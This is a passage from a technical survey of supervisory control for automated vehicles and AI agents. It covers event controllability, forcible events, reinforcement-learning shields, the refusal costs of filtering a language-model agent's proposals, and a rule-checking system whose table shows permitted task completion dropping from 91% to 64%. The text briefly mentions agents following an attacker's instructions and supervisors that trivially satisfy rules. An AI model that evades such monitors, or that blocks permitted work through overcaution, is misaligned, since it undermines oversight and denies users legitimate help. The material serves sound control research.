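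| Two phases, completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first design, nothing ends a freeze. A release that has approval when the freeze begins can never start, and a rollout already under way can finish only by entering a forbidden state. Neither situation has a safe path to a marked state, so the deletion algorithm removes both. It then removes the same two stages without a freeze, because an incident could occur at either of them. This leaves 22 of the 26 safe states. The supervisor must prevent all approvals, so no release ever goes live.

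An abort event lets a rollout caught in a freeze end, but an unused approval is still stuck, so the closed loop reaches the same 20 states. Adding the thaw solves this problem too, because an approved release can wait for the freeze to end. The third design therefore appears to work. The agent may start a rollout, and if an incident occurs, the supervisor holds the rollout back until the thaw.

However, the supervisor can't stop a rollout from finishing once it has started. The fourth design differs from the third only in treating the end of a rollout as an event the supervisor can't prevent. A rollout that is under way during a freeze may now finish and put the system in a forbidden state, so the algorithm deletes that stage. It also deletes the stage in which a rollout is under way without a freeze, because an incident could occur there. The abort event does not help, because the supervisor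 can allow an abort but can't make it happen before the rollout finishes.

This leaves 26 safe states. No rollout is under way in any of them, so every safe supervisor, nonblocking or not, must prevent rollouts from starting. The third and fourth designs describe the same machinery, and the third seems to work only because its list of controllable events is wrong.

A designer can make the same mistake without misclassifying any event. In the toolkit that Hendriks and colleagues describe, an event is physically impossible if the plant model does not permit it, but if only a requirement forbids it, the supervisor must disable it. If the designer left the event of finishing a rollout during a freeze out of the plant model, the program would treat it as impossible, and the one-phase design would again appear safe. This version is harder to find because a reviewer would have to notice a missing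 event.

### When the reviewer's decision is uncontrollable

The maximally permissive supervisor for the fourth design is safe and nonblocking, but it achieves this by disabling the reviewer's approval. Since no rollout can start, an approval would leave the run stuck. A run can then end only when the patch fails its checks or the reviewer rejects it. Gu and Zhu class human decisions as uncontrollable, but in these five comparisons they treat the review and the judgment of the test results as controllable.

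Whether this is accurate depends on what the event stands for. Approvals take effect only through the trusted component, which could refuse to record them. In that sense an approval is controllable, but a reviewer whose only effective answer is "no" is not really reviewing anything. If the event stands for the reviewer's own decision, it is uncontrollable. When Gu and Zhu treat both the review and the judgment in this way, the deletions in the fourth design spread back through the whole workflow:

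1. The algorithm deletes the states with an unused approval, because no rollout can follow.
2. It deletes the states in which the review is pending, because the reviewer might approve. The reviewer might also reject the patch, but the supervisor can't ensure this.
3. It deletes the states in which the agent is about to request a review, because the request is the only way forward.
4. It deletes the states in which the test results await judgment, because the judgment might be favourable.
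5. It deletes everything earlier, including the initial state, because every path forward now leads to a deleted state.

Only six states remain, namely the three acceptable endings, each with and without a freeze. The initial state is not among them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

The run gets stuck because, once a release is approved, the supervisor has no permitted way to finish. The freeze rule alone doesn't cause this failure, since a supervisor that refuses every rollout would still be safe. If the designer added an event for withdrawing an approved release and counted withdrawal as an acceptable ending, a safe nonblocking supervisor would exist again. That supervisor still couldn't release anything, so successful synthesis does not show that the agent can do its job.

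### A publishing step that the supervisor can refuse

The fifth design changes the deployment mechanism. The infrastructure still completes a started rollout on its own, but completion now only stages the release, and a separate controllable event publishes it. If an incident occurs before publication, the supervisor disables the publishing event until the thaw.

The system can now enter a forbidden state only through an event that the supervisor can disable. The algorithm therefore deletes only the two forbidden states, and the closed loop reaches the other 30. The supervisor disables only one event that the model allows, publishing during a freeze. It never needs to interfere with the review, so the result is the same whether or not the reviewer's decision is controllable.

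The extra step helps only if publishing takes effect immediately. If publishing took several minutes and an incident could occur in the meantime, an accurate model would need one event for the start of publication and another, uncontrollable event for its completion. The designer would then face the same problem as in the fourth design. Gu and Zhu exclude this case by assuming that an action takes effect at the same moment as the model records it.

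A designer who can't add such a step could instead weaken the rule to forbid only starting a rollout during a freeze. The one-phase design meets this weaker rule even if the supervisor disables nothing. But a release could then go live during an incident, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

### The lane-change module of an autonomous car

Gu and Zhu's release agent is a small constructed example, but Krook, Zita and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, ran into a similar problem with real driving software. They studied the lateral state manager, a 223-line MATLAB module then under development at Zenuity. A separate planner decides which lane the car should be in and sends the module a request for left, right or no change. The module tracks how far a lane change has progressed and passes commands to a third component,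 which computes the path. The module runs in a rapid cycle and receives the current request each time.

The engineers translated the lane change module's code by hand into an automaton with 75 locations and 17 variables, which has 370,864 states when written out in full. They then required that the direction stored in the module never differ from the planner's request at two updates in a row. Zita, Mohajerani and Fabian (2017), in *Application of formal verification to the lane change module*, had already checked the module and found several faults, which they reproduced in the actual code with unit tests. One fault broke this rule and could lead to a collision.

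Krook and colleagues explain it with a simplified version of the module. The module stores the requested direction only before a lane change begins. During the change, it checks whether there is still a request, but not its direction. If the planner then switches directly from left to right, the module continues the change to the left.

The engineers could not find a good repair by hand, so Krook and colleagues tried to compute one. Together, the plant and the rule have 923,854 states. They used three synthesis methods from the Supremica toolkit:

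- The first method worked on the whole model at once. In about ten seconds, it removed 406,684 states and produced a supervisor with 517,170 states.
- The second combined and simplified the components gradually. It took about half a second and produced three smaller supervisors, the largest with 346 states.
- The third used binary decision diagrams and produced a list of conditions on the events of the original model.

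All three results allowed the same behaviour, but only the third was readable. The first was far too large to inspect. The second was smaller, but the method had merged and removed states, which made it practically impossible to relate to the original code. Krook and colleagues point out that an engineer could not have told from either whether the car could still turn left. The third result consisted of conditions that referred to the variables in the code.

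The conditions showed that the supervisors enforced the rule by restricting the planner's requests, without repairing the module. Once the request had differed from the stored direction, they allowed the request to change only to the stored direction. But the request is an input to the module, and the module can't stop the planner from sending it. The module could ignore a disallowed request, but then the rule would hold only for the module's own copy of the request, while the planner was still requesting the other lane.

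When Krook and colleagues made the request events uncontrollable, synthesis failed. The module has no event that changes its stored direction during a lane change, so if the planner changes its request then, the supervisor cannot make the two match again by disabling events. The researchers next added a controllable event that let the supervisor set the stored direction to any value. Synthesis then succeeded, but the supervisor copied the request into the stored direction whenever the two differed, which satisfied the rule without producing the intended behaviour.

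The repair was a small manual change to make the module compare the requested direction with the stored one during a lane change, and leave the lane-change state if they differ. In the simplified model, this was enough to satisfy the rule. No supervisor could have made this change, because a supervisor can only remove behaviour, and the faulty module had no transition for abandoning a lane change when the planner requested the opposite direction.

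The first supervisors still had some use. The planner's request is uncontrollable for the lane-change module, but the planner itself can withhold it. If the planner's developers accepted the supervisors' conditions as a requirement and built the planner to meet them, the rule would hold for the two components together. Krook and colleagues note that the synthesis had revealed a missing requirement as well as an error in the code. Until someone takes responsibility for that requirement, the guarantee holds only if the planner happens to meet it.

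### Later work on automated driving

*Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles* (Krook, 2022) attributes the failure in this study mainly to the reuse of a model made for verification. That model did not separate the module from its environment. Verification doesn't need the distinction, because it checks only whether some sequence of events breaks the rule, whichever component causes each event. Without the distinction, however, a synthesis program may solve the problem by restricting the environment.

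Krook and others later worked on a planner that stops a car safely when something fails, for example when a faulty GPS sensor causes the car to lose its position. They first designed it by hand and checked it against a model. Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, then tried to compute it instead, using Supremica and a tool based on a different theory. They hoped this would let engineers spend less time writing and checking software and more time getting the models and requirements right.

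Krook reports that most of the requirements carried over to the new study, but the researchers had to split the model into the planner and its environment. Krook considers this separation a major advantage of synthesis because it makes the planner's assumptions about its environment explicit. Inspecting the computed planners also revealed errors in the environment model and the requirements. However, Krook found results with more than about 20 closely connected states very difficult to understand, which limits this kind of inspection.

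In another of Krook's examples, two cars take turns choosing their speeds, and each round represents a step in time. A supervisor that could disable the event starting a new round could avoid every collision by preventing time from advancing. Krook describes how making that event uncontrollable would rule this out. The correct classification is obvious here, but the designer still has to enter it in the model.

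In *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) continued the work on the lane-change module and verified it with three methods. Selvaraj also developed a way to learn formal models automatically from driving software, which avoids the errors people make when translating code by hand. Someone still has to classify the events, because running a module can show which events follow which, but not which of them another component could prevent. The thesis also presents methods for finding subtle modelling errors that could lead someone to prove a faulty design safe.

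### Finding the missing step

When synthesis fails, the designer can check which states the algorithm deleted first and which uncontrollable event caused the deletion. For the release agent, the algorithm starts with the forbidden states and next deletes those with a rollout under way, because the supervisor cannot prevent the rollout from completing. The supervisor therefore needs another opportunity to refuse after the rollout has started. For the lane-change module, the failure showed that nothing could correct the stored direction once a lane change had begun.

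After finding the gap, the designer still has to decide how to fill it. Adding a publishing step was enough for the release agent because the freeze rule captured what the designers wanted. In the lane-change module, the added step produced a useless supervisor because the rule required only that two variables agree, and the easiest way to satisfy it was to copy one into the other. The engineers still had to work out what the car should do when the planner changed its request.

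A successful synthesis needs checking too, but the designer only has to review the events that the supervisor disables and identify which component would prevent each one. If the supervisor never disables an event, it makes no difference to safety whether that event is really controllable. In the fifth design for the release agent, the supervisor disables only one event, and the trusted component can prevent it. In the fourth, the events to check would include the reviewer's approval, and for the lane-change module they would include the planner's requests.

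The toolkit that Hendriks and colleagues describe makes such a list easy to obtain, because it gives each controllable event a condition containing the restrictions the supervisor adds. The designer also has to include any events that the original requirements restrict directly.

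## Forcing events when waiting is unsafe

All the supervisors described so far protect the plant by preventing events. This is not enough for a moving car that loses its GPS signal, because the car may leave the road unless something makes it brake.

Suppose a model of the car has four states: driving with a working sensor, driving with a failed sensor, stopped, and off the road. The car starts in the first state. *Sensor failure* takes it to the second, and *leave road* can then take it off the road. Both events are uncontrollable. *Brake* is controllable and takes the car from either driving state to the stopped state. The stopped state is marked and the off-road state is forbidden.

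The deletion algorithm first removes the off-road state. It then removes the state with the failed sensor, because a supervisor can allow the car to brake but can't make it brake before it leaves the road. Finally, it removes the initial state, because the sensor could fail at any time, so no safe supervisor exists. If the model began with the car parked, a safe supervisor would exist, but it would never let the car start.

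When waiting is unsafe, a supervisor needs to be able to cause an event. Events it can cause are called forcible. Forcing one pre-empts other events that were possible at the same moment, so they do not happen.

### Acting before the clock ticks

Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, represented waiting by adding an event called *tick*, which stands for one step of a global clock. In their theory, a forcible event can pre-empt a tick. Every event other than *tick* has a lower and an upper time bound, so a model can include a vehicle that arrives one or two ticks after it departs.

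Suppose the car cannot leave the road until two ticks after the sensor fails. The supervisor can let one tick pass and then force the car to brake before the second. *Leave road* is still uncontrollable, but the car stops before that event becomes possible. If the car could leave the road immediately, forcing would not help, because in this version of the theory a forced event can pre-empt only a tick of the clock.

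The controllability condition still requires the specification to allow, after every allowed string, each uncontrollable event that the plant can produce. It now also requires the specification to allow *tick* if the plant can produce it, unless the specification allows a forcible event at that point. *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) describes *tick* as formally controllable, although only a forcible event can pre-empt it. A supervisor therefore can't avoid a collision just by stopping time.

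*Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the condition to a delivery vehicle that moves between five zones. The vehicle must leave one of the storage zones within one tick (two minutes) of arriving, and road maintenance closes one route through that zone. At one point, the supervisor disables the departure along the closed route and forces one of the other two departures before the next tick.

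This supervisor is nonblocking, but the vehicle can still wait in another storage zone for any number of ticks. Zhang and colleagues want it to reach a customer zone within 10 minutes and the charging zone within 18. They therefore define a stronger property, bounded-time nonblocking, which limits the number of ticks on every path to the relevant marked states. They show how to compute the maximally permissive supervisor that guarantees it.

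Time can also be continuous. *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events* (Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian, 2021) computes supervisors directly from models with real-valued clocks, because converting these models to finite automata can produce a huge number of states.

### Forcing without a clock

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) removes the clock and lets a forcible event pre-empt any other event, including an uncontrollable one. After each string, the supervisor returns either a set of allowed events that includes all the uncontrollable ones, as before, or a set containing only forcible events, one of which then happens.

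An event can be forcible without being controllable. Reniers and Cai give the example of landing a plane, which a supervisor can force within some period but cannot prevent, since the plane has to land eventually. Crossing a street is both forcible and controllable, because a pedestrian can hurry across in front of a slow car or give up on crossing in front of a fast one.

Let F be the set of forcible events. A specification K is forcibly controllable if, for every string s in K̄, at least one of these conditions holds:

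- for every uncontrollable event u, if su ∈ L, then su ∈ K̄;
- sf ∈ K̄ for some f in F, and sσ ∉ K̄ for every event σ outside F.

The first condition is ordinary controllability at s. The second applies when an uncontrollable event after s would violate the specification. The specification must then allow a forcible event after s that can pre-empt the uncontrollable one, and must not allow any event there that the supervisor cannot force, because forcing would pre-empt that event too. Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor can achieve a nonempty specification exactly when the specification is forcibly controllable.

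Let K contain every string that keeps the car on the road. After *sensor failure*, the plant can produce *leave road*, which K forbids, so K is not controllable. But if *brake* is forcible, K meets the second condition there, because *brake* is the only event K allows next. At the start, K allows *sensor failure*, so the first condition holds. K is therefore forcibly controllable.

The deletion algorithm must also account for forcing. When an uncontrollable event leads from a state to a deleted one, the algorithm looks for a forcible event that leads to a remaining state before deleting the state. If it finds one, it keeps the state and removes the state's outgoing transitions for events that are not forcible. If it later deletes all the states that the forcible events lead to, it must delete this state too. The bound on the running time does not change.

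| State of the car | Disabling only | Disabling and forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, sensor working | deleted | kept |
| Driving, sensor failed | deleted | kept, supervisor forces *brake* |
| Stopped | kept | kept |
| Off the road | forbidden | forbidden |

Forcing pre-empts harmless events as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the failed sensor could recover by itself. A rule that allows both recovery and braking after a failure cannot be enforced, because the supervisor cannot force the car to brake and still leave the sensor time to recover. The largest enforceable part of this rule makes the car brake after every failure.

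A designer can also no longer check prefix-closed rules separately. Suppose the car can either stop in its lane or pull onto the shoulder, and both events are forcible. One rule forbids stopping in the lane and another forbids using the shoulder. A supervisor can enforce either rule alone, but not both together, because it would have no event left to force. Reniers and Cai prove the general point with an abstract example of the same form.

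Unions of forcibly controllable specifications are forcibly controllable, so a largest one exists. However, the largest specification may allow several forcible events at the same point, and a real device has to pick one. Reniers and Cai point out that there is generally no maximally permissive supervisor if the supervisor may name only one event at a time.

In one example, a first machine makes parts and a second machine takes them, with room for one part between them. As with the factory buffer, a supervisor that can only disable events must keep the first machine from starting while that space is full. If the supervisor can force the second machine to start, it can let the first machine run and have the second take the waiting part before the first finishes another. If it can also force the second machine to finish, it can let both machines run while a part waits.

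Whether a machine can finish on command depends on the equipment, as does whether an event is controllable. Forcing an event requires more of the equipment than disabling one, because the forced event must occur before any other event. An untimed model cannot show whether brakes act quickly enough. If *brake* only begins a slowdown, the model needs another state in which the car is still moving, and *leave road* may still be possible there.

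The same assumption could fix the design for Gu and Zhu's release agent in which a safe supervisor had to prevent every rollout. If the supervisor could force the abort event, it could allow rollouts to start, then abort any that an incident interrupted. The release would be safe only if the abort always took effect before the rollout finished.

### Forcing after an unseen failure

If the supervisor cannot observe the sensor failure, it cannot wait for the failure before forcing the car to brake. To be safe, it must force braking from the start, because otherwise the car could drive on with a failed sensor.

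*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, from July 2026, gives the exact condition for such cases, called forcing consistency. For each observation, there must be a single set of events to force that suits every history that could have produced it. After each of these histories, one of two things must hold:

- If the plant can produce any event in the set, the specification allows exactly those members of the set that the plant can produce.
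- If the plant can produce none of them, the specification allows everything that the plant can do next.

In the car example, the set must contain *brake* to keep a car with a failed sensor on the road. But a car with a working sensor can also brake, so forcing would stop it too, even though the rule allows it to continue.

The paper proves that a supervisor that only forces events can achieve a nonempty prefix-closed specification exactly when the specification is forcing consistent. Enforceability with full observation is not enough. In one example, three histories look the same to the supervisor, and it must force a certain event after one of them. Forcing only that event pre-empts an acceptable event after the second history. Adding this second event to the set of forced events solves that problem but still pre-empts an acceptable event after the third history, and the supervisor cannot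 force this third event.

There may also be no most permissive supervisor. In another example, the plant can take one of two paths, and the supervisor can't observe which. A dangerous event is possible only on the second path. One supervisor forces the plant onto the first path and then lets it run freely. Another forces it onto the second path and then forces a safe event. Each allows something the other forbids, and no supervisor can safely allow everything that either one allows.

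The paper tests for forcing consistency by trying every subset of the forcible events for each state estimate, so the number of subsets doubles with each additional forcible event. It leaves faster algorithms, and supervisors that can also disable events, to future work.

### A planner that stops the car safely

The sensor failure in the car example comes from work on the Research Concept Vehicle, an electric test vehicle at the Swedish university KTH. The vehicle has to drive from one parking lot to another. If a safety-critical system fails on the way, a planner must choose what the vehicle does next.

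In its model, the hand-written planner started a safe-stop manoeuvre if and only if a failure occurred. When Krook and colleagues tried to compute the planner in 2020, they still allowed the manoeuvre only after a failure, but no longer required it after every failure. A sensor might fail when the vehicle has almost reached its goal, and a safe stop would then be unnecessary.

The 2020 version had four main requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal, reach a condition of minimal risk, or make an emergency stop. It must always eventually stop. It may begin a safe-stop manoeuvre only after a failure, and it may brake as hard as possible only if no such manoeuvre is available.

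Krook and colleagues compared Supremica with TuLiP, a program that uses reactive synthesis to build a controller that chooses its own actions. The designer writes the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One such formula is "Always, if the vehicle has made a safe stop, then a failure has occurred".

Reactive synthesis treats the problem as a game in which the controller and its environment take turns. The designer lists assumptions φₑ about the environment and guarantees φₛ that the controller must provide. The controller has to satisfy

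φₑ → φₛ

whatever the environment does. An ordinary "if–then" would leave a loophole, because the formula is also true when the assumptions are false. Krook (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars*, explains that TuLiP closes it by requiring that the controller not be the first to break the safety rules. Otherwise a controller could satisfy the formula by making the environment's assumptions impossible to meet. The first supervisors for the lane-change module evaded their task in a similar way, by restricting the planner's requests.

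For the last part of the journey, TuLiP produced a planner with 73 states and Supremica produced one with 116, each in less than a second. Supremica's planner allowed everything that TuLiP's did and more, because Supremica aims for a maximally permissive supervisor, which keeps every safe choice open, while TuLiP aims for a controller with one response to each input.

The methods also differ in the progress they guarantee. In the TuLiP model, a vehicle with a path and a working sensor eventually reaches its goal. In the Supremica model, the supervisor only has to keep the goal reachable, so the planner needs another component to choose among the allowed events. After a sensor failure, this component should obviously start the safe-stop manoeuvre. It should then wait for the vehicle to stop instead of requesting a new path, but Krook and colleagues found it unclear how a general-purpose component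 would determine this.

TuLiP's planner needs no such component, but its choices can hide errors in the requirements. Krook and colleagues' formula mistakenly allowed hard braking after any sensor or path-planning failure, even if a safe-stop manoeuvre was available. TuLiP's planner happened to choose the manoeuvre, so it seemed to follow the intended rule. Supremica's planner allowed both hard braking and the manoeuvre, which exposed the mistake. Krook warns that a later change to the requirements could remove good behaviour that a controller shows only by chance.

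At first, TuLiP's planner also stopped the vehicle unrealistically, by cancelling the current path as if a moving vehicle had no stopping distance. Krook and colleagues had to add a requirement to rule this out.

If the requirements contradict each other, both programs return an empty result with no explanation, although Supremica lets the designer simulate the uncontrolled plant to look for the cause. The models also left out the vehicle's exact position and speed, because including paths of varying length would have created too many states. They relied on the assumption that a lower-level controller never drives past the end of a path. Meeting a requirement such as "do not crash" would then depend largely on that controller, which was not designed with either program.

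Krook suggests combining a safety supervisor with a separate, possibly learned, component that chooses comfortable actions. Gu and Zhu's agent similarly uses a language model to propose actions and a supervisor to filter them. This design works as long as the agent can safely do nothing. If safety requires an action, something other than the language model must be able to start it.

### When stopping is safe

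Krook and colleagues treat stopping as the minimal risk condition when a car on an otherwise empty, low-speed road can no longer determine its position. They still consider hard braking less safe than a planned manoeuvre, because of the sudden deceleration and where the car may end up. Krook adds that a car that brakes excessively by mistake risks being hit from behind. On a busy road, an accurate model would need an uncontrollable event in which another vehicle hits the stopped car. If that event led to a forbidden state, the stopped state would no longer be safe, and forcing the car to brake would not solve the problem.

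A supervisor that only disables events can always halt safely by disabling every controllable event. The system may then never finish its task, but it stays inside the largest safe set.

A supervisor that forces events can let the plant enter states from which uncontrollable events alone lead to a forbidden state. Both driving states in the car example are of this kind. If the supervisor crashes or reacts too slowly in such a state, the plant may reach the forbidden state. A designer can find these states by computing the largest safe set with and without forcing, since they appear only in the set computed with forcing.

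The same problem can arise in software. Suppose an agent replaces a website's access rules by deleting the old ones and then installing new ones. Between the two steps, anyone can get in. If the supervisor refuses all further calls at this point, the site stays open.

A supervisor that can only disable events must therefore prevent the agent from deleting the old rules first. If the website can hold both sets at once, the agent can install the new rules before it removes the old ones, and the supervisor can safely halt the agent at any point. If the website cannot hold both, the supervisor needs a forcible event, such as restoring the old rules from a copy. The trusted component must carry out this event itself, because a language model that has stopped responding or is following an attacker's instructions may never propose it.

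Handing the task to a human is safe only if the human is ready to take over and the system stays safe until they do. Krook and colleagues rejected this option for the vehicle because a driver who is not involved in the driving cannot reliably take over when a critical system fails, and there may be no driver in the car.

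## Agents that try again after a refusal

In the basic theory, an event that the supervisor disables does not occur, and nothing else changes. When a supervisor blocks an action by a learning agent or a language-model agent, the agent receives an error message or a different reward, then proposes a different action or the same one again.

Retries do not weaken the safety proof. A refused proposal is not an event in the plant, so the plant stays in the same state, and the supervisor refuses the proposal again each time the agent repeats it. But retries take time and money, and refusals affect what an agent learns and does next. Even under a nonblocking supervisor, a run never finishes if the agent keeps proposing a forbidden action.

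### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action at each time step, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring the most reward. To learn, it has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and some of these may be dangerous. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, both during and after training. *Follow the STARs* (2025), which concerns shields for policies that have already been learned, traces shielding to the monitoring of running programs and the formal supervision of control software.

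Bloem and others proposed shields for ordinary systems in 2015. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied them to learning agents, and a conference version followed in 2018. The designer supplies one automaton for the safety rule and another for the environment. The environment model can be rough, but it must include everything the real environment can do. A program combines the two automata into a game in which the environment chooses an observation and the agent then chooses an action. The winning region W contains the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

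{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

A maximally permissive supervisor for a safety rule works the same way, with W as the largest safe set and the observations as uncontrollable events. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the designer's model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. Within such limits, the agent learns to save heating energy.

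This kind of shield has no marked states, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish a task. It also assumes that the agent acts at every time step, so it must always allow at least one action, whereas a supervisor can disable every controllable event and wait. If the shield allows only one action, it in effect forces it, as when the tank is nearly empty and the valve has to open.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The supervisor that kept a robot with a faulty motor from turning right twice in a row worked this way. A post-posed shield instead checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

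### Learning from blocked actions

Under a preemptive shield, the agent learns as if the unsafe actions did not exist. Under a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about an action that it proposed but never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two possibilities:

- The agent receives a punishment for the proposal. It can then learn that the action is unsafe without causing any harm.
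- The agent credits the proposal with the reward for the replacement. It then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, since the shield always turns it into a safe one.

Neither option guarantees that the trained agent will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the part of the agent that estimates the value of actions on the action carried out, not only on the unsafe action the agent proposed.

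The choice matters more when the shield is still learning. Early in training, the shield may let through an unsafe action that brings a high reward, and the agent may keep proposing that action after the shield starts blocking it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prevent this by giving each blocked action a value of zero. Their theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so no action can have a value below zero. They prove that, under standard conditions on the learning process, the agent's estimates converge to the best values achievable with the permitted actions.

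RECREG limits the probability of a violation but does not rule violations out. It trains a backup policy solely for safety. The shield accepts an action if the backup policy could then take over without exceeding the risk allowed for that step, and the allowed risks add up to no more than the overall limit. As with a supervisor, the guarantee holds whatever the agent proposes, provided the shield estimates the risks correctly.

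Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with an earlier method, ProbShield, on four small simulated tasks. Both methods knew the exact probabilities of the environment.

| Task | Required probability of safety | RECREG: average return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: average return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
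| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG achieved higher returns than ProbShield on every task. Each method fell short of the required safety on one task, but within the measurement error. Two shields can therefore offer similar protection but lead to very different returns. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its more complicated set of actions, which makes learning harder.

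Shielding can reduce violations without slowing learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a slippery cliff beside lava. Shielded agents reached a high reward early in training with few violations. An unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

Learning becomes harder when the shield has to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agent's experience. The agent may then need to try actions that the shield does not yet allow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off between safety and exploration. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shield can violate its safety requirement if it treats its best estimates as exact. The shield in that paper allows for a range of possible probabilities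 and becomes less restrictive as its estimates improve.

### When each refusal costs a model call

A language-model agent usually doesn't retrain between proposals, but each new proposal requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu study this overhead in what they call the replanning closed loop. In each round, either an uncontrollable event occurs, which adds nothing to a running total, or the agent makes a proposal. A refused proposal adds 1 to the total and leaves the state unchanged. An accepted proposal changes the state and adds c, a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. If c is 0, the total is the number of refusals, and if c is 1, it is the number of model calls. The supervisor's intrusiveness is the expected total by the end of the run, plus any penalty the designer attaches to a poor ending.

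A maximally permissive supervisor refuses as little as possible in every state, but Gu and Zhu show with a small example that it can be a bad choice for keeping this cost low. In the example, an agent has to reach a goal. At the start, it proposes entering a room with probability a and going directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. Inside the room, it proposes an unsafe action with probability b and leaving for the goal with probability 1 − b. The supervisor can refuse any of these actions.

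The room itself is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the unsafe action. Once inside, the agent makes exactly k unsafe proposals before it proposes to leave with probability bᵏ(1 − b), which gives an average of b/(1 − b) refusals. It enters with probability a, so the expected number of refusals per run is

ab/(1 − b)

A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent into the room. By the same reasoning, it expects to make

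a/(1 − a)

refusals before the agent proposes the direct route. The table compares the two supervisors for a = 0.5 and b = 0.95. Its last row assumes that the agent fails if it has not finished after ten model calls.

| | Maximally permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected refusals | 9.5 | 1 |
| Expected model calls | 11 | 2 |
| Chance of failing within ten calls | 32% | 0.1% |

Both supervisors are safe and nonblocking. The stricter one causes fewer refusals when b(2 − a) > 1. For a = 0.5, this means b > 2/3. As b approaches 1, the ratio of refusals under the more permissive supervisor to refusals under the stricter one grows without limit.

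Allowing more actions in a state never increases the expected number of refusals during a visit to that state. The stricter supervisor therefore reduces refusals only by keeping the agent out of a state where it tends to propose unsafe actions. The deletion algorithm does not remove this state, because the supervisor can refuse those actions every time.

### When to refuse a safe action

Gu and Zhu derive a rule for deciding which safe actions are worth refusing. Let J(q) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state q. If the maximally permissive supervisor allows an action that leads from q to q′, the less intrusive supervisor also allows it exactly when

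c + J(q′) ≤ 1 + J(q)

The left side is the cost of accepting the action and continuing from the new state, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and continuing from the old one. In the room example, if only refusals count, finishing takes 19 refusals from inside the room and 1 from the start. Letting the agent in therefore leads to 19 refusals, while refusing leads to 2, the current one and 1 more.

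The costs of different states depend on one another, so a program has to compute them together. This takes time polynomial in the number of reachable states. The resulting supervisor allows the most behavior of any supervisor with the lowest possible intrusiveness.

In the release agent's workflow, the tests and the security scan may run in either order, but the rule can determine which runs first. Suppose the agent often requests a rollout too early, but only when the tests have run and the scan has not. If the probability of such a request in that state is above 43/60, or about 72%, the rule makes the scan run first. At 90%, the early requests would add about 4.4 refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor. Running the scan first adds only about 1.2, because the agent never reaches that state.

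The rule needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action, and a bad estimate can lead to many more model calls. Suppose the agent nearly always proposes entering the room but almost never proposes the unsafe action there, with a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. If the designer wrongly estimates these values as 0.5 and 0.99, the rule selects the stricter supervisor, and the agent needs 100 model calls on average instead of 2. The agent remains safe, because the rule never allows an action that the maximally permissive supervisor forbids.

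### Agents that adapt or give up

The cost results also assume that the agent is a stationary proposer, meaning that its proposals depend only on the current state, so after a refusal it chooses again with the same probabilities. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may adapt, repeat the refused call every time or abandon the task. In those cases the comparison between supervisors may not hold, but safety is unaffected.

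If the agent in the room example never repeats a refused proposal, the maximally permissive supervisor makes ab = 0.475 refusals on average and the stricter one makes a = 0.5, so the two refuse almost equally often. An agent that always repeats its last proposal will never finish once it has been refused, even under a nonblocking supervisor. A stationary agent that has some chance of proposing each permitted action is certain to finish eventually.

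Gu and Zhu also assume that the agent can't see which actions the supervisor would accept. A designer could instead show the agent a list of those actions, as a preemptive shield does. The supervisor would never refuse an agent that kept to the list, although a language model may still propose an action that isn't on it.

Another option is to explain each refusal. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, returns a message that identifies the broken rule and, where possible, the step the agent should take first. For example, if an agent tries to issue a refund too early, the message can include an instruction to check the refund policy. These messages are meant to change the agent's next proposal, so the agent should not behave like a stationary proposer.

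The paper reports tests of ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The tests measured how often the agent completed tasks the rules permitted and how often it correctly refrained from completing those they forbade.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% |
| Rules added to the prompt | 64% | 94% |
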